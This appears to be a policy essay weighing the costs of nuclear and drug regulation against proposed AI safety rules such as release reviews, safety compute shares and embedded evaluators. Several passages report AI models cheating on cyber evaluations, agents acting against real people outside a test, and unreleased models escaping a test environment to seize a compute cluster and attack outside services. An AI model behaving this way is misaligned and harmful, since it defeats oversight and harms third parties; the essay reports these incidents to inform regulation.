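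A 1980 survey of construction workers at nuclear sites found that they spent nearly three-quarters of their hours unproductively. Each week they lost about 11 hours waiting for materials and tools, 8 to crowded work areas and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 to redoing work. They lost only 2.6 hours waiting for inspections. Rule changes may have caused some of the other losses by disrupting the schedule, but a tool may also be missing because the warehouse is badly run.

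The timing of a requirement can matter more than its content. The Institute for Progress reports that the changes required after Three Mile Island added an estimated 10% to the labour cost of a new plant and 15% to its materials cost. Those increases are far smaller than the 2.8-fold cost of reactors that were half-built at the time of the accident. Those sites had other problems too, but the difference is what we would expect if tearing out and rescheduling work costs far more than designing it correctly from the start.

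The two newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, suffered from both rule changes and poor management. In 2009 the NRC required Westinghouse to make the containment design withstand an aircraft strike, seven years after the company applied for approval. But *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) cites a government report that attributes the problems to incomplete engineering, late deliveries, inexperienced workers and components that failed tests 40% to 80% of the time. Building large sections in factories was supposed to save money, but did not. Fortune (2023) reported that Vogtle was seven years late and $17 billion over budget, and that overruns had driven Westinghouse into bankruptcy.

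Komanoff, the analyst who documented the growth of nuclear rules, now supports building more reactors. In *Nuclear Power* (2026), he blames Vogtle's cost on its lead owner, Georgia Power, and forecasts that new American reactors will average $8,200 per kilowatt or less before interest. If he is right, a company can build reactors under today's rules for much less than Vogtle cost.

### What interest adds

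A company borrows or raises billions of dollars to build a reactor, which earns nothing until it runs. If the company spends a total of C evenly over T years and pays interest at a rate r, compounded continuously, the amount it owes on opening day is:

C × (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

If the company borrows $5 billion at 8% interest over six years of construction, it owes about $6.4 billion at the end. If the same work takes twelve years, it owes about $8.4 billion. The longer schedule adds about $2 billion in interest to the cost of the same plant.

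| Course of the project | Spent on the work | Owed on opening day |
|---|---|---|
| Construction takes 6 years | $5 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Construction takes 12 years | $5 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Construction takes 6 years, then the finished plant waits 2 years | $5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Construction takes 12 years and rework adds $2 billion, spread evenly | $7 billion | $11.8 billion |

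A two-year delay at the end of construction costs $1.1 billion in interest because the company has already spent all the money. The same delay before construction starts would add none of this interest, but the company would still pay its staff and would earn its revenue later.

This is why Koomey and colleagues object so strongly to overnight costs. The interest rate also affects how much of the extra cost Forsyth and colleagues attribute to financing. They assume 4%, which they acknowledge is very low for the 1980s, and attribute 18% of the typical plant's extra cost to financing. Using 8% in their formula would raise that to about 31%.

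### The reform of nuclear licensing

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and run a new reactor. The order also required a review of all the agency's regulations. It called ALARA unscientific, along with the assumption behind it that any dose of radiation carries some risk. The NRC then proposed dropping ALARA in 2026.

The Department of Energy opened a pilot programme for reactors that do not need an NRC licence. If a company later applies for a licence for one of these designs, the NRC is supposed to focus on risks and safety issues that the department has not already reviewed.

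AI companies' demand for electricity was one reason for the hurry. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who supports applying nuclear hazard analysis to AI, criticise the reform in a report for the AI Now Institute. They call the deadlines arbitrary because even designs with no safety record are subject to them. They also object that the White House has weakened the NRC's independence and told it to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy on radiation limits, although both departments have an interest in expanding AI quickly. They attribute nuclear power's good safety record to the practices that the government is now relaxing.

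The Breakthrough Institute, which supports reform, argues that later rules made only marginal improvements to a technology that was already very safe. It notes that people living within 50 miles of Three Mile Island received an average dose of about 2 millirem, a small fraction of the dose from a chest X-ray. But the dose was low partly because the containment building worked, so the accident also supports strict design requirements.

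An 18-month limit mainly shortens the wait before construction, when delay costs least. By itself, it would not stop the NRC from ordering changes to a half-built plant. Pielke recommends that Congress allow such changes only if the NRC finds a substantial hazard. This would remove one of the best-documented causes of high costs without requiring the NRC to accept a weaker design at the start.

### The physical part of AI

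A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, that the developer's computers adjusted during training. Copying the file costs almost nothing. If users discover a fault after release, the developer can often correct it with a little more training or a filter and update every copy it runs itself, whereas a reactor owner cannot correct a containment wall this way.

But somebody has to build the data centres that train and run the model. OpenAI announced a $100 billion investment in them, and by 2025 AI companies were asking for an additional 5 to 50 gigawatts by 2028, according to Guerra and Khlaaf. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt. If $100 billion worth of data centres stood idle for a year, interest at 8% would be about $8 billion.

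A data centre under construction resembles an unfinished reactor, but AI safety rules would seldom leave the data centre idle. The bills in Congress mostly regulate what a company does with its models. A company that could not use its chips for one model could usually use them for another or rent them out, whereas an unfinished reactor has no other use.

Training is the closer counterpart to nuclear construction, because a new requirement can arrive when much of the work is done. At the imaginary company's cost of $20,000 a year per chip, a training run that uses 100,000 chips for three months costs $500 million. Suppose a regulator then requires the model to refuse a new category of dangerous requests. If 2% more training is enough, the company spends another $10 million. But if the regulator forbids certain training data that the model has already learned from, the company may have to start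 again, a true backfit that would cost another $500 million and take another three months.

A gate or a rule about training data could impose such a requirement, but a plain safety share could not, because it does not depend on what is in the model.

### A late reactor and a late model

Suppose the imaginary company has finished its $500 million model but has to wait six months before releasing it. Interest on the training cost comes to about $20 million. The company keeps selling its older model, which earns $1 billion a month instead of the $1.3 billion the new one would have earned. Over the six months, it loses $1.8 billion in sales but still takes in $6 billion. It can also use the new model internally while it waits.

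If the $5 billion reactor sat idle for six months after it was finished, its owner would pay about $260 million in interest and earn no revenue from it.

The comparison is less favourable to AI in two respects. A young company with no older model to sell is in much the same position as the reactor owner. Also, a reactor can run for 60 to 80 years, so a late start postpones its income, whereas a model may be out of date within a year. A six-month delay could use up half the time in which customers would pay extra for the model, and a competitor might win those customers permanently.

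A safety share doesn't cause such a wait, though it could slow research. How much it would slow the most advanced models depends on how the company uses its remaining chips.

### Fixed and open-ended costs

A company can calculate the cost of a share in advance, regardless of what dangers people discover that year. But ALARA has no fixed cost ceiling, because it applies even to operators who already meet the dose limit.

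Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that ALARA inevitably pushes the cost of nuclear power up to that of its competitors. This could happen if a regulator judges what is reasonable by what the operator can afford. If a builder saved $100 million, the regulator might then consider more shielding reasonable, and the saving would disappear. Under a safety share, by contrast, a company that cut its research budget by $100 million would also owe less for safety.

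Guerra and Khlaaf reject this account of ALARA. Like Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, they say ALARA permits trade-offs between dose and cost. They accept that some regulators and companies may in practice aim for the lowest possible dose, but think officials should correct that practice and keep the principle. The cost studies cannot settle this dispute because they break costs down by activity or by company and give no separate figure for ALARA.

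ALARA at least lets an operator stop when a further reduction in radiation dose would cost too much, whereas a company must spend its full safety share even if the last billion dollars doesn't improve safety.

The cost of a required share stays fixed only while the percentage does, and AI Futures Project would raise the percentage if early results were good. Suppose the imaginary company is using 250,000 chips for a four-month training run, and the required share rises from 10% to 25% of its million chips at the halfway point. If it takes all 150,000 extra chips from that run, the remaining two months of work will take five. It will keep the work already done, because developers save copies of a model during training and can continue from the latest one. As with settling a reactor's design before pouring the concrete, the company could avoid the delay if each increase were announced several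 months ahead.

A safety share could also become more expensive even if the percentage stayed the same. Much of the money in the reactor boom went to engineers, supervisors and records, and companies had to follow changing guides and satisfy inspectors who interpreted the same rules differently. Auditors of a safety share might likewise demand a justification for every experiment, or change their minds about what counts as safety work after a company has planned its year. To keep the total cost close to the stated percentage, the law could fix the definition of safety work for a year at a time and count the cost of audits towards the share.

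## Can review keep up with models that change within weeks?

How much a wait for a regulator matters depends on how long the review takes and how soon a newer model replaces the one under review. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its results on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 around the start of May 2026. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and, in mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra, an average of one new model every nine or ten weeks.

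| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Three phases of drug trials | About 2 to 7 years |
| Standard FDA review of the results | About 10 months |
| Construction of a reactor, in the two model plants of 1987 | 6 to 8 years |
| NRC decision on a new reactor, under the 2025 order | Up to 18 months |
| Design and construction of AISI's hardest cyber test | 5 months |
| White House review of a model, under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days |
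| Gap between new OpenAI models, May to November 2026 | 9 or 10 weeks on average |

At that pace, OpenAI would have four successors ready before the FDA finished a standard review of one model. But most of the years spent testing a drug go to waiting for patients' bodies to respond, and software tests have no comparable delay. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent four days in November testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI launched the model within about a week.

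A regulator with finished tests could therefore run them within 30 days. Building the tests and interpreting the results take longer. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so its staff cannot rely on the scores alone. AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's launch.

Broader judgments take months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The delay makes such a warning less useful. The previous round was also slow. In May, METR (2026) published its review of a February report on Claude Opus 4.6.

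If every release needed approval, developers would probably change how they release models. They might save up improvements for one or two large releases a year, as aircraft makers do. That would shorten the review queue but make each model harder to judge by comparison with the last.

### Tests that become too easy

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that imitates a small company with weak defences. AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security. The hardest of these, Zero Energy, followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a network and, unlike earlier ranges, contained no weak path for models to find.

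The range lasted for one round of testing. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in during every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

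The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore do not show what a criminal could do with the public version. But they gave a clear answer on whether a model can break into a well-defended network unaided, which is what a gate might test. AISI considered the results support for OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the most serious level on the company's scale for cyber ability.

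The range is much less useful for judging the next model, which cannot score higher than 100%. It also gave no advance warning, because scores went from complete failure to complete success with nothing in between. If OpenAI kept up its pace and a replacement took another five months to build, the company would release two more models before the replacement was ready.

Tests with several levels of difficulty may stay useful for longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that include finding unknown flaws in real software. From Sol to Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" tasks, so those can still be used to measure progress. But Sol did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, which suggests that human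 judgments of difficulty are poor predictors of how well a model will do.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, the length would double while AISI built a range like Zero Energy and more than quadruple during a ten-month review.

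### What counts as a new model

A tablet does not change after the FDA approves it. If the manufacturer wants to change how it makes the drug, the rules depend on how much harm the change could do. The manufacturer must get approval before making a major change, notify the agency of a moderate one, and include a minor one in its annual report. These rules work because chemists can check whether the new tablet contains the same substance in the same dose.

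An AI product has more parts that can change. *Fine-tuning*, a short period of extra training, alters the model's weights. A developer can also leave the weights alone and give the model new instructions, more computing time for each task, or tools such as a web browser. Any of these changes can affect what the product does, and AISI has examples of several.

AISI found that raising a test's compute limit changed how capable a model appeared. It also found that when developers protected protein models by removing dangerous material from the training data, fine-tuning might undo that protection. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a more serious problem. The institute had given AI agents internet access for a cyber test, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people and systems outside the task.

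Safeguards can change too. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in phases, with checks on its answers as it writes them, monitoring of accounts, and different levels of access for different users. The combination varied from model to model. A regulator's approval of GPT-5.6 with these safeguards would not cover the same weights without them. A phased release also leaves it unclear whether the review must be finished before the preview or before everyone gets access.

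Any gate therefore needs a rule about which changes require another review. The amount of extra training is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it has two weaknesses. Suppose the law requires a new review after any update that adds 5% to a model's training compute. A company could make six updates of 4% each and add over a quarter more training than the regulator had examined. The law could prevent this by counting all training since the last review. But a small amount of fine-tuning that removed the model's refusals still wouldn't trigger a review, nor would a new tool that required no training.

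Thresholds based on test scores would catch more of these changes, as long as the tests still work. Someone would have to run the tests after every update, but computers can do much of that work.

### Approval for software that keeps changing

The FDA has already faced this problem on a smaller scale, because some software, such as an app that detects an irregular heartbeat, is legally a medical device. The app's maker may want to update it every few weeks, while a new application for a changed device can take months.

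In 2017 the FDA began a pilot of *precertification* with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Roche. Officials would appraise how a company developed and tested software, protected patients, handled security and learned from problems, instead of examining each product from scratch. A company with a good appraisal could sell lower-risk software after a shorter review, or none, and would then give the agency data on how the software performed in use.

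The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 without making it permanent. Its closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that the agency could not carry out the approach under existing law. Officials had to work within the ordinary review procedures, and the participating companies had few products suitable for testing the approach. The FDA thought fast-changing devices could benefit from a new kind of regulation, but only Congress could authorise it.

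The pilot is weak evidence about whether appraising companies works, because the FDA had the authority to try only parts of the idea. A new AI law could grant the rest. Appraisal would still suit frontier AI less well than heartbeat apps, because even a careful company can build a model with abilities it did not expect. Reviewing OpenAI's procedures could not have shown that GPT-6 Astra would break into a network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to breach in every attempt.

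Congress did adopt a narrower idea in December 2022, when it let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and their risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application.

Suppose a program finds 90% of the lung tumours in a set of test scans. Its plan might allow the company to release versions retrained on scans from new hospitals, as long as they still find at least 90% and raise no more false alarms than before. The company would need another review if it wanted the program to look for broken ribs as well, because that would be a new medical use.

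A similar plan could work for small updates to a general-purpose model. A developer might agree in advance that it could train the model further to reduce false answers, as long as the new version scored no higher on tests of dangerous abilities and refused harmful requests at least as often. Most updates would then not have to wait for review.

But the tumour program has one purpose, and doctors can establish the right answer for each scan. Retraining might make it worse at finding tumours, but it will not teach it to hack. With a general-purpose model, training meant to improve programming may also improve hacking, so the developer would have to repeat tests that seem unrelated to the change. A plan also could not cover a successor as different as GPT-6 Astra was from GPT-5.6 Sol, because nobody could describe its abilities in advance. Reviewers would still have to review a major new model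 from each leading company every few months.

### Deadlines

Lawmakers can limit the wait by setting a deadline. The 1992 law that brought faster drug reviews gave the FDA target dates for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that approvals bunched in the weeks before those deadlines. It then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

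| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs had these problems. FDA staff also challenged the data in a letter to the journal. Another explanation is that reviewers needed all the available time for the most difficult drugs, which would have had more problems anyway. But then we would expect drugs that overran their deadlines to have at least as many problems, and the comparison group included such drugs.

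Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a fuller study in 2012. They also found signs that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion, when the agency consults outside advisers and decides what to tell doctors. The evidence is good enough to take seriously, but it does not give a reliable estimate of the harm.

An FDA reviewer who misses a target date can still refuse the drug. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a much weaker arrangement for AI, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Once the federal testing office CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it failed to finish on time because it lacked staff or equipment, or for some other reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

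The blueprint therefore gives CAISI less power than the FDA had before 1962, when the FDA could at least reject a drug within 60 days. CAISI could not reject a model, even if it finished its review early. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could still face liability for severe harm.

Khan objects that the rule would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. That could easily happen, as AISI's experience shows. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its agents acted against real people, and it resumed most of its work only around 1 October. If an American evaluator had to stop in the same way, developers could release untested any model whose deadline fell during the pause.

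One argument for OpenAI's rule is that, without a deadline, a government could hold back a company's model indefinitely by doing nothing, and the company would be held up by a staff shortage it did not cause. Khan accepts that there is value in keeping a single government censor out of the decision, but suggests giving CAISI a limited extension if it runs late. She also proposes matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations.

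Expanding review would cost much less than delaying models. Khan says a House draft implied a CAISI budget of about $100 million a year. The hypothetical company with a finished $500 million model lost $300 million in sales for each month it waited. Companies in that position could pay fees for extra reviewers, as drug companies have done since 1992, and still lose less than they would by waiting. But training people to test frontier models takes time even with more funding, and most people who can do it already work for the companies or a few small nonprofits.

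### Assessors inside the companies

Outside experts could also follow a model during development, so that they already know it well when release approaches. The NRC's resident inspectors do something similar at nuclear plants. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining a finished model shortly before launch is too late for some dangers. For example, a model in internal use might interfere with its successor's training. Risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model alone does not cover, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

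METR had already tried reviewing models without waiting for a launch. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, whether or not they planned to release them.

Two companies went further in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed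 in advance, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

These terms are an improvement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or remove any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, but readers had to rely on its goodwill.

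OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control during training, tests and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

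The OpenAI assessors have narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the company has not kept that promise. At OpenAI's recent pace, a four-month project would span one or two releases, but a six-week project might start and finish between releases.

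Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest American bank groups in 2014, so a team of six is small by comparison. Bank examiners also have the legal power to demand records, and their agencies can punish a bank. The AI assessors work at the companies' invitation, and none can stop a release.

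A law could give permanent assessors those powers. They could then raise objections during training, when a change is easier to make, and would need less time for the final decision. They would also need protection from the company's influence, since people who work with its staff every day may come to share their outlook or hope for a job there. OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which guard against the hope of a job better than against a shared outlook.

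### A share has no queue, but its percentage can age

A safety share avoids the review queue because it applies continuously, however often a company releases or updates its models. An auditor could check last quarter's records without delaying a new release.

Delays in auditing still do some harm. If an auditor discovers in December that the company did too little safety work in March, the company can make up the hours, but it may be too late to study the March model before people use it.

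Customers also couldn't tell from an audit whether a particular model is safe, because a company could comply all year and still release one that broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs.

The right percentage can change as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into Zero Energy was about 39% of GPT-6 Astra's, so the same spending would pay for roughly two and a half times as many break-ins. A rule based on chip counts doesn't reflect that change. The company might need more safety work because each chip can do more harm, or less because better models also make each hour of safety research more productive. A fixed percentage stays right only if these effects cancel out.

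Congress could let a regulator adjust the percentage, but changing a binding rule usually requires public notice, a comment period and a reasoned explanation. Companies also need advance notice to avoid interrupting work under way. With six months' notice, OpenAI could release two more models before a higher percentage took effect.

The law could instead set increases in advance and tie them to test results. For example, the share might rise from 10% to 15% once any model broke into a hardened network without help. Companies would know the rule years ahead but might not know when it would apply. Until GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range, results on it gave no sign that an increase was close.

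## Do mandates hold back the frontier or only delay release?

A drug company earns almost nothing from a medicine before the FDA approves it. American rules let companies charge patients for an experimental drug only in limited cases, and only to recover costs. Requiring approval before sale therefore affects research years earlier. Investors fund laboratories because they expect sales, so they invest less when they expect a long review or a refusal. Companies also fund new research from sales of older drugs, so each late approval leaves them less to spend.

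Unlike a drug awaiting approval, an unreleased AI model can help build its successor. Restricting release can slow that work only indirectly, mainly by reducing the developer's income.

### Unreleased models at work

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* adds that by June Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

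Unreleased models can also do harm. An Institute for Progress study of automated AI research describes how unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered these models. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios.

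Some outsiders get a model before the public does. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and he opened it to everyone on 13 October. On the day of the announcement, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored the model level with GPT-6 Astra on the company's own index (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The frontier had therefore moved about two weeks before the public could use the model.

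Selected people outside Google were already getting access to the model in those two weeks, so it had been released in the sense defined earlier. But a law that covered only public release would not yet have applied to it.

### China's rule for public services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer the public in mainland China services that generate text, images, sound or video. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

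A Chinese developer can therefore train a model and use it for its own research without meeting these requirements, although other laws on data and security still apply. The exemption makes sense for a rule largely about content, because a model can't spread forbidden material to the public if the public can't reach it. It makes less sense for a rule about dangerous abilities, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

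American proposals differ on whether to regulate models before release. The MONITOR Act would require approval only at release, while the SAFE AI draft would also require tests before internal use. California's SB 53 already covers internal use, but only through reporting. It requires quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks, as a reader of AI Futures Project's plan pointed out.

### How much internal use speeds up research

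An unreleased model does more to advance the frontier if it makes research much faster. Developers have plenty of evidence that AI speeds up particular tasks. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI agents and engineers together finished one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier.

But a sixfold gain on one task can speed up a whole project by much less. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which engineers spend 40 writing code and 60 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding six times faster, the project still takes about 67 days, which is only one and a half times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would take 60 days.

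In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

In late November, Kavukcuoglu seemed to give a different account. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He was speaking to the Financial Times and did not claim that the process runs on its own, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Before Argon, it had gone more than seven months without a new model above its cheaper Flash class.

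Both accounts can be true. Four releases in five weeks may be four versions of one research effort, so they do not show that capabilities were growing faster. AI may also have become a major part of the work just as further progress became harder, so that Google needed it to keep up its old pace. Google had reason to play down runaway progress in a safety report and to promote it in a newspaper interview. The report is still the better evidence, because it assesses research from end to end, while a faster launch schedule shows only how often Google releases models.

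Other companies' figures are inconclusive. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's tests suggest its Mythos models started a new, steeper trend, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, with five to seven days each. The result is striking, but it comes from one project where progress could be scored, and much research has no such score.

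The speed-up could become much larger. In a simple METR forecast, AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested full automation by 2028. The Institute for Progress cautions that even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at today's rate.

A gate at release would not restrict this work. Research would continue at its normal speed before release if internal use adds little, but if it adds a lot, the developer's private models would pull further ahead of the publicly available ones. The Institute for Progress lists such a gap among the risks of automated research because it could give one company a large economic advantage, or an advantage in cyberattacks and persuasion.

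### What lost sales do to research budgets

A safety requirement that must be met before release could still slow the frontier, mainly through lost income. The hypothetical company with a finished $500 million model lost $1.8 billion in sales during a six-month wait. If it took the whole loss out of its $12 billion annual research budget, it would spend 15% less on research for a year.

The real cut would probably be smaller. Investors who expect the regulator to approve the model might cover the gap, as they cover the cost of training it. Until the model is released, the company could also do research with the chips it would have used to serve it. If serving the model would have taken 50,000 more chips, using them for research would add an eighth to the company's 400,000 research chips for half a year, offsetting a little over 40% of the cut.

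The cut could be larger for a young company with no older model to sell. Investors might also refuse to fund a model that the regulator could block permanently. In those cases, the developer's position is similar to a drug company's.

Delaying a model's release also deprives its developer of useful information, because developers learn from customers' complaints and can train on some of their data. But competitors lose too, because they cannot train their own models on the answers of a model that only its developer can use. Delay might therefore slow the companies behind the leader more than the leader itself.

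### What a share takes from capabilities research

A safety share applies to internal work, so it can slow the frontier directly. The size of the slowdown depends on where the company gets the chips for the safety work.

Suppose the imaginary company uses 5% of its 400,000 research chips for safety and the law raises the minimum to 25%. If all the extra safety chips come from capabilities research, that research falls from 380,000 chips to 300,000, a cut of 21%. Safety's share grows fivefold, but capabilities research still gets three quarters of the chips.

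There are two simple ways to turn that cut into lost time. One assumes that the company's models are as good as its capabilities compute allows, and that this compute keeps growing. If it grows by a factor g each year, the lag in months is:

12 × ln(compute before ÷ compute after) ÷ ln g

With compute tripling each year, the company reaches every level of capabilities compute about 2.6 months later than it otherwise would. If compute only doubled each year, the lag would be about 4.1 months. The lag does not grow, because the company's compute still grows at the same rate from the lower starting point.

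The other method assumes that the speed of progress varies with the square root of compute, because doubling experiments does not double useful discoveries. The square root of 0.79 is 0.89, so progress is about 11% slower. Research that would have taken a year at a steady pace takes about thirteen and a half months. The delay grows for as long as the rule lasts and exceeds 2.6 months after a little under two years of work.

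By the square-root rule, a 15% cut in research compute for one year would set progress back by about a month. So even if the company with the delayed model cut its research spending by the full amount of its lost sales, the public would wait six months for the model, while the frontier would be set back by about one month.

Managers might prefer to meet a required safety share with chips that now serve customers. The company would keep its 380,000 capabilities chips and increase its safety chips from 20,000 to about 127,000, a quarter of the larger research total. The extra 107,000 would be 18% of the chips now serving customers. The frontier would not slow, but customers would get slower answers or higher prices, and at its current earnings per chip the company would lose about $2.1 billion a year in sales. That loss might reduce research later, as a delayed release would, but investors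 could again fill the gap.

A safety share can therefore affect mainly customers, as a requirement at release would. To be sure of slowing the frontier, a law would have to limit capabilities compute directly or keep developers from cutting the compute that serves customers.

### How much compute matters

The square root is only an assumption, and there is evidence for both higher and lower values. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more compute and half from better software. Better software comes from both researchers' ideas and experiments, and a rule about chips doesn't change the number of researchers.

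Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 improvements to the early, most expensive stage of training, all used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. But among improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, so a cap that had little effect in the past might have more later. A company also still needs a large training run to use an improvement after finding it.

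Simulations with a modified version of AI Futures Project's forecasting model suggest that compute matters more than the square-root rule implies. If a company cut all its research compute to a tenth and kept it there, progress would be about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times, compared with 3.2 times under the square-root rule. If the simulated relationship held for small cuts, the 21% cut would slow progress by about 17% instead of 11%. These figures depend partly on a poll of AI researchers about how much they rely on experiments, so they are informed guesses.

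Comparing companies offers a rough check. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). With compute tripling yearly, a tenfold difference would mean a lag of about 25 months. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at only four to eight months, though that estimate covers the whole country and those two companies may be further behind. AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to copying, through training on the answers of American models and using American algorithms. A company subject to a safety share could also copy a leader that was exempt, but if all the leading companies had to meet the same share, they would have nobody ahead of them to copy.

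### The effect of the customer-service floor

AI Futures Project's plan reserves at least 70% of compute for serving customers, so developers can't take the easy route of meeting a safety share by cutting customer compute below that level. The plan leaves 5% of compute for capabilities research, or the equivalent of 10% counting the help the group expects from safety research.

The lag depends heavily on how a company initially divides its compute. The table assumes a company that uses 60% for capabilities, 40% for customers and none for safety. It applies the lag formula to each part of the plan, with compute tripling every year.

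| Rule | Customers | Safety | Capabilities | Capabilities, counting help from safety research | Effect on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% | None |
| 25% safety minimum, with chips from customers | 15% | 25% | 60% | 65% | About 1 month ahead |
| 25% safety minimum, with chips from capabilities | 40% | 25% | 35% | 40% | 4.4 months behind |
| 70% customer minimum only | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% | 7.6 months behind |
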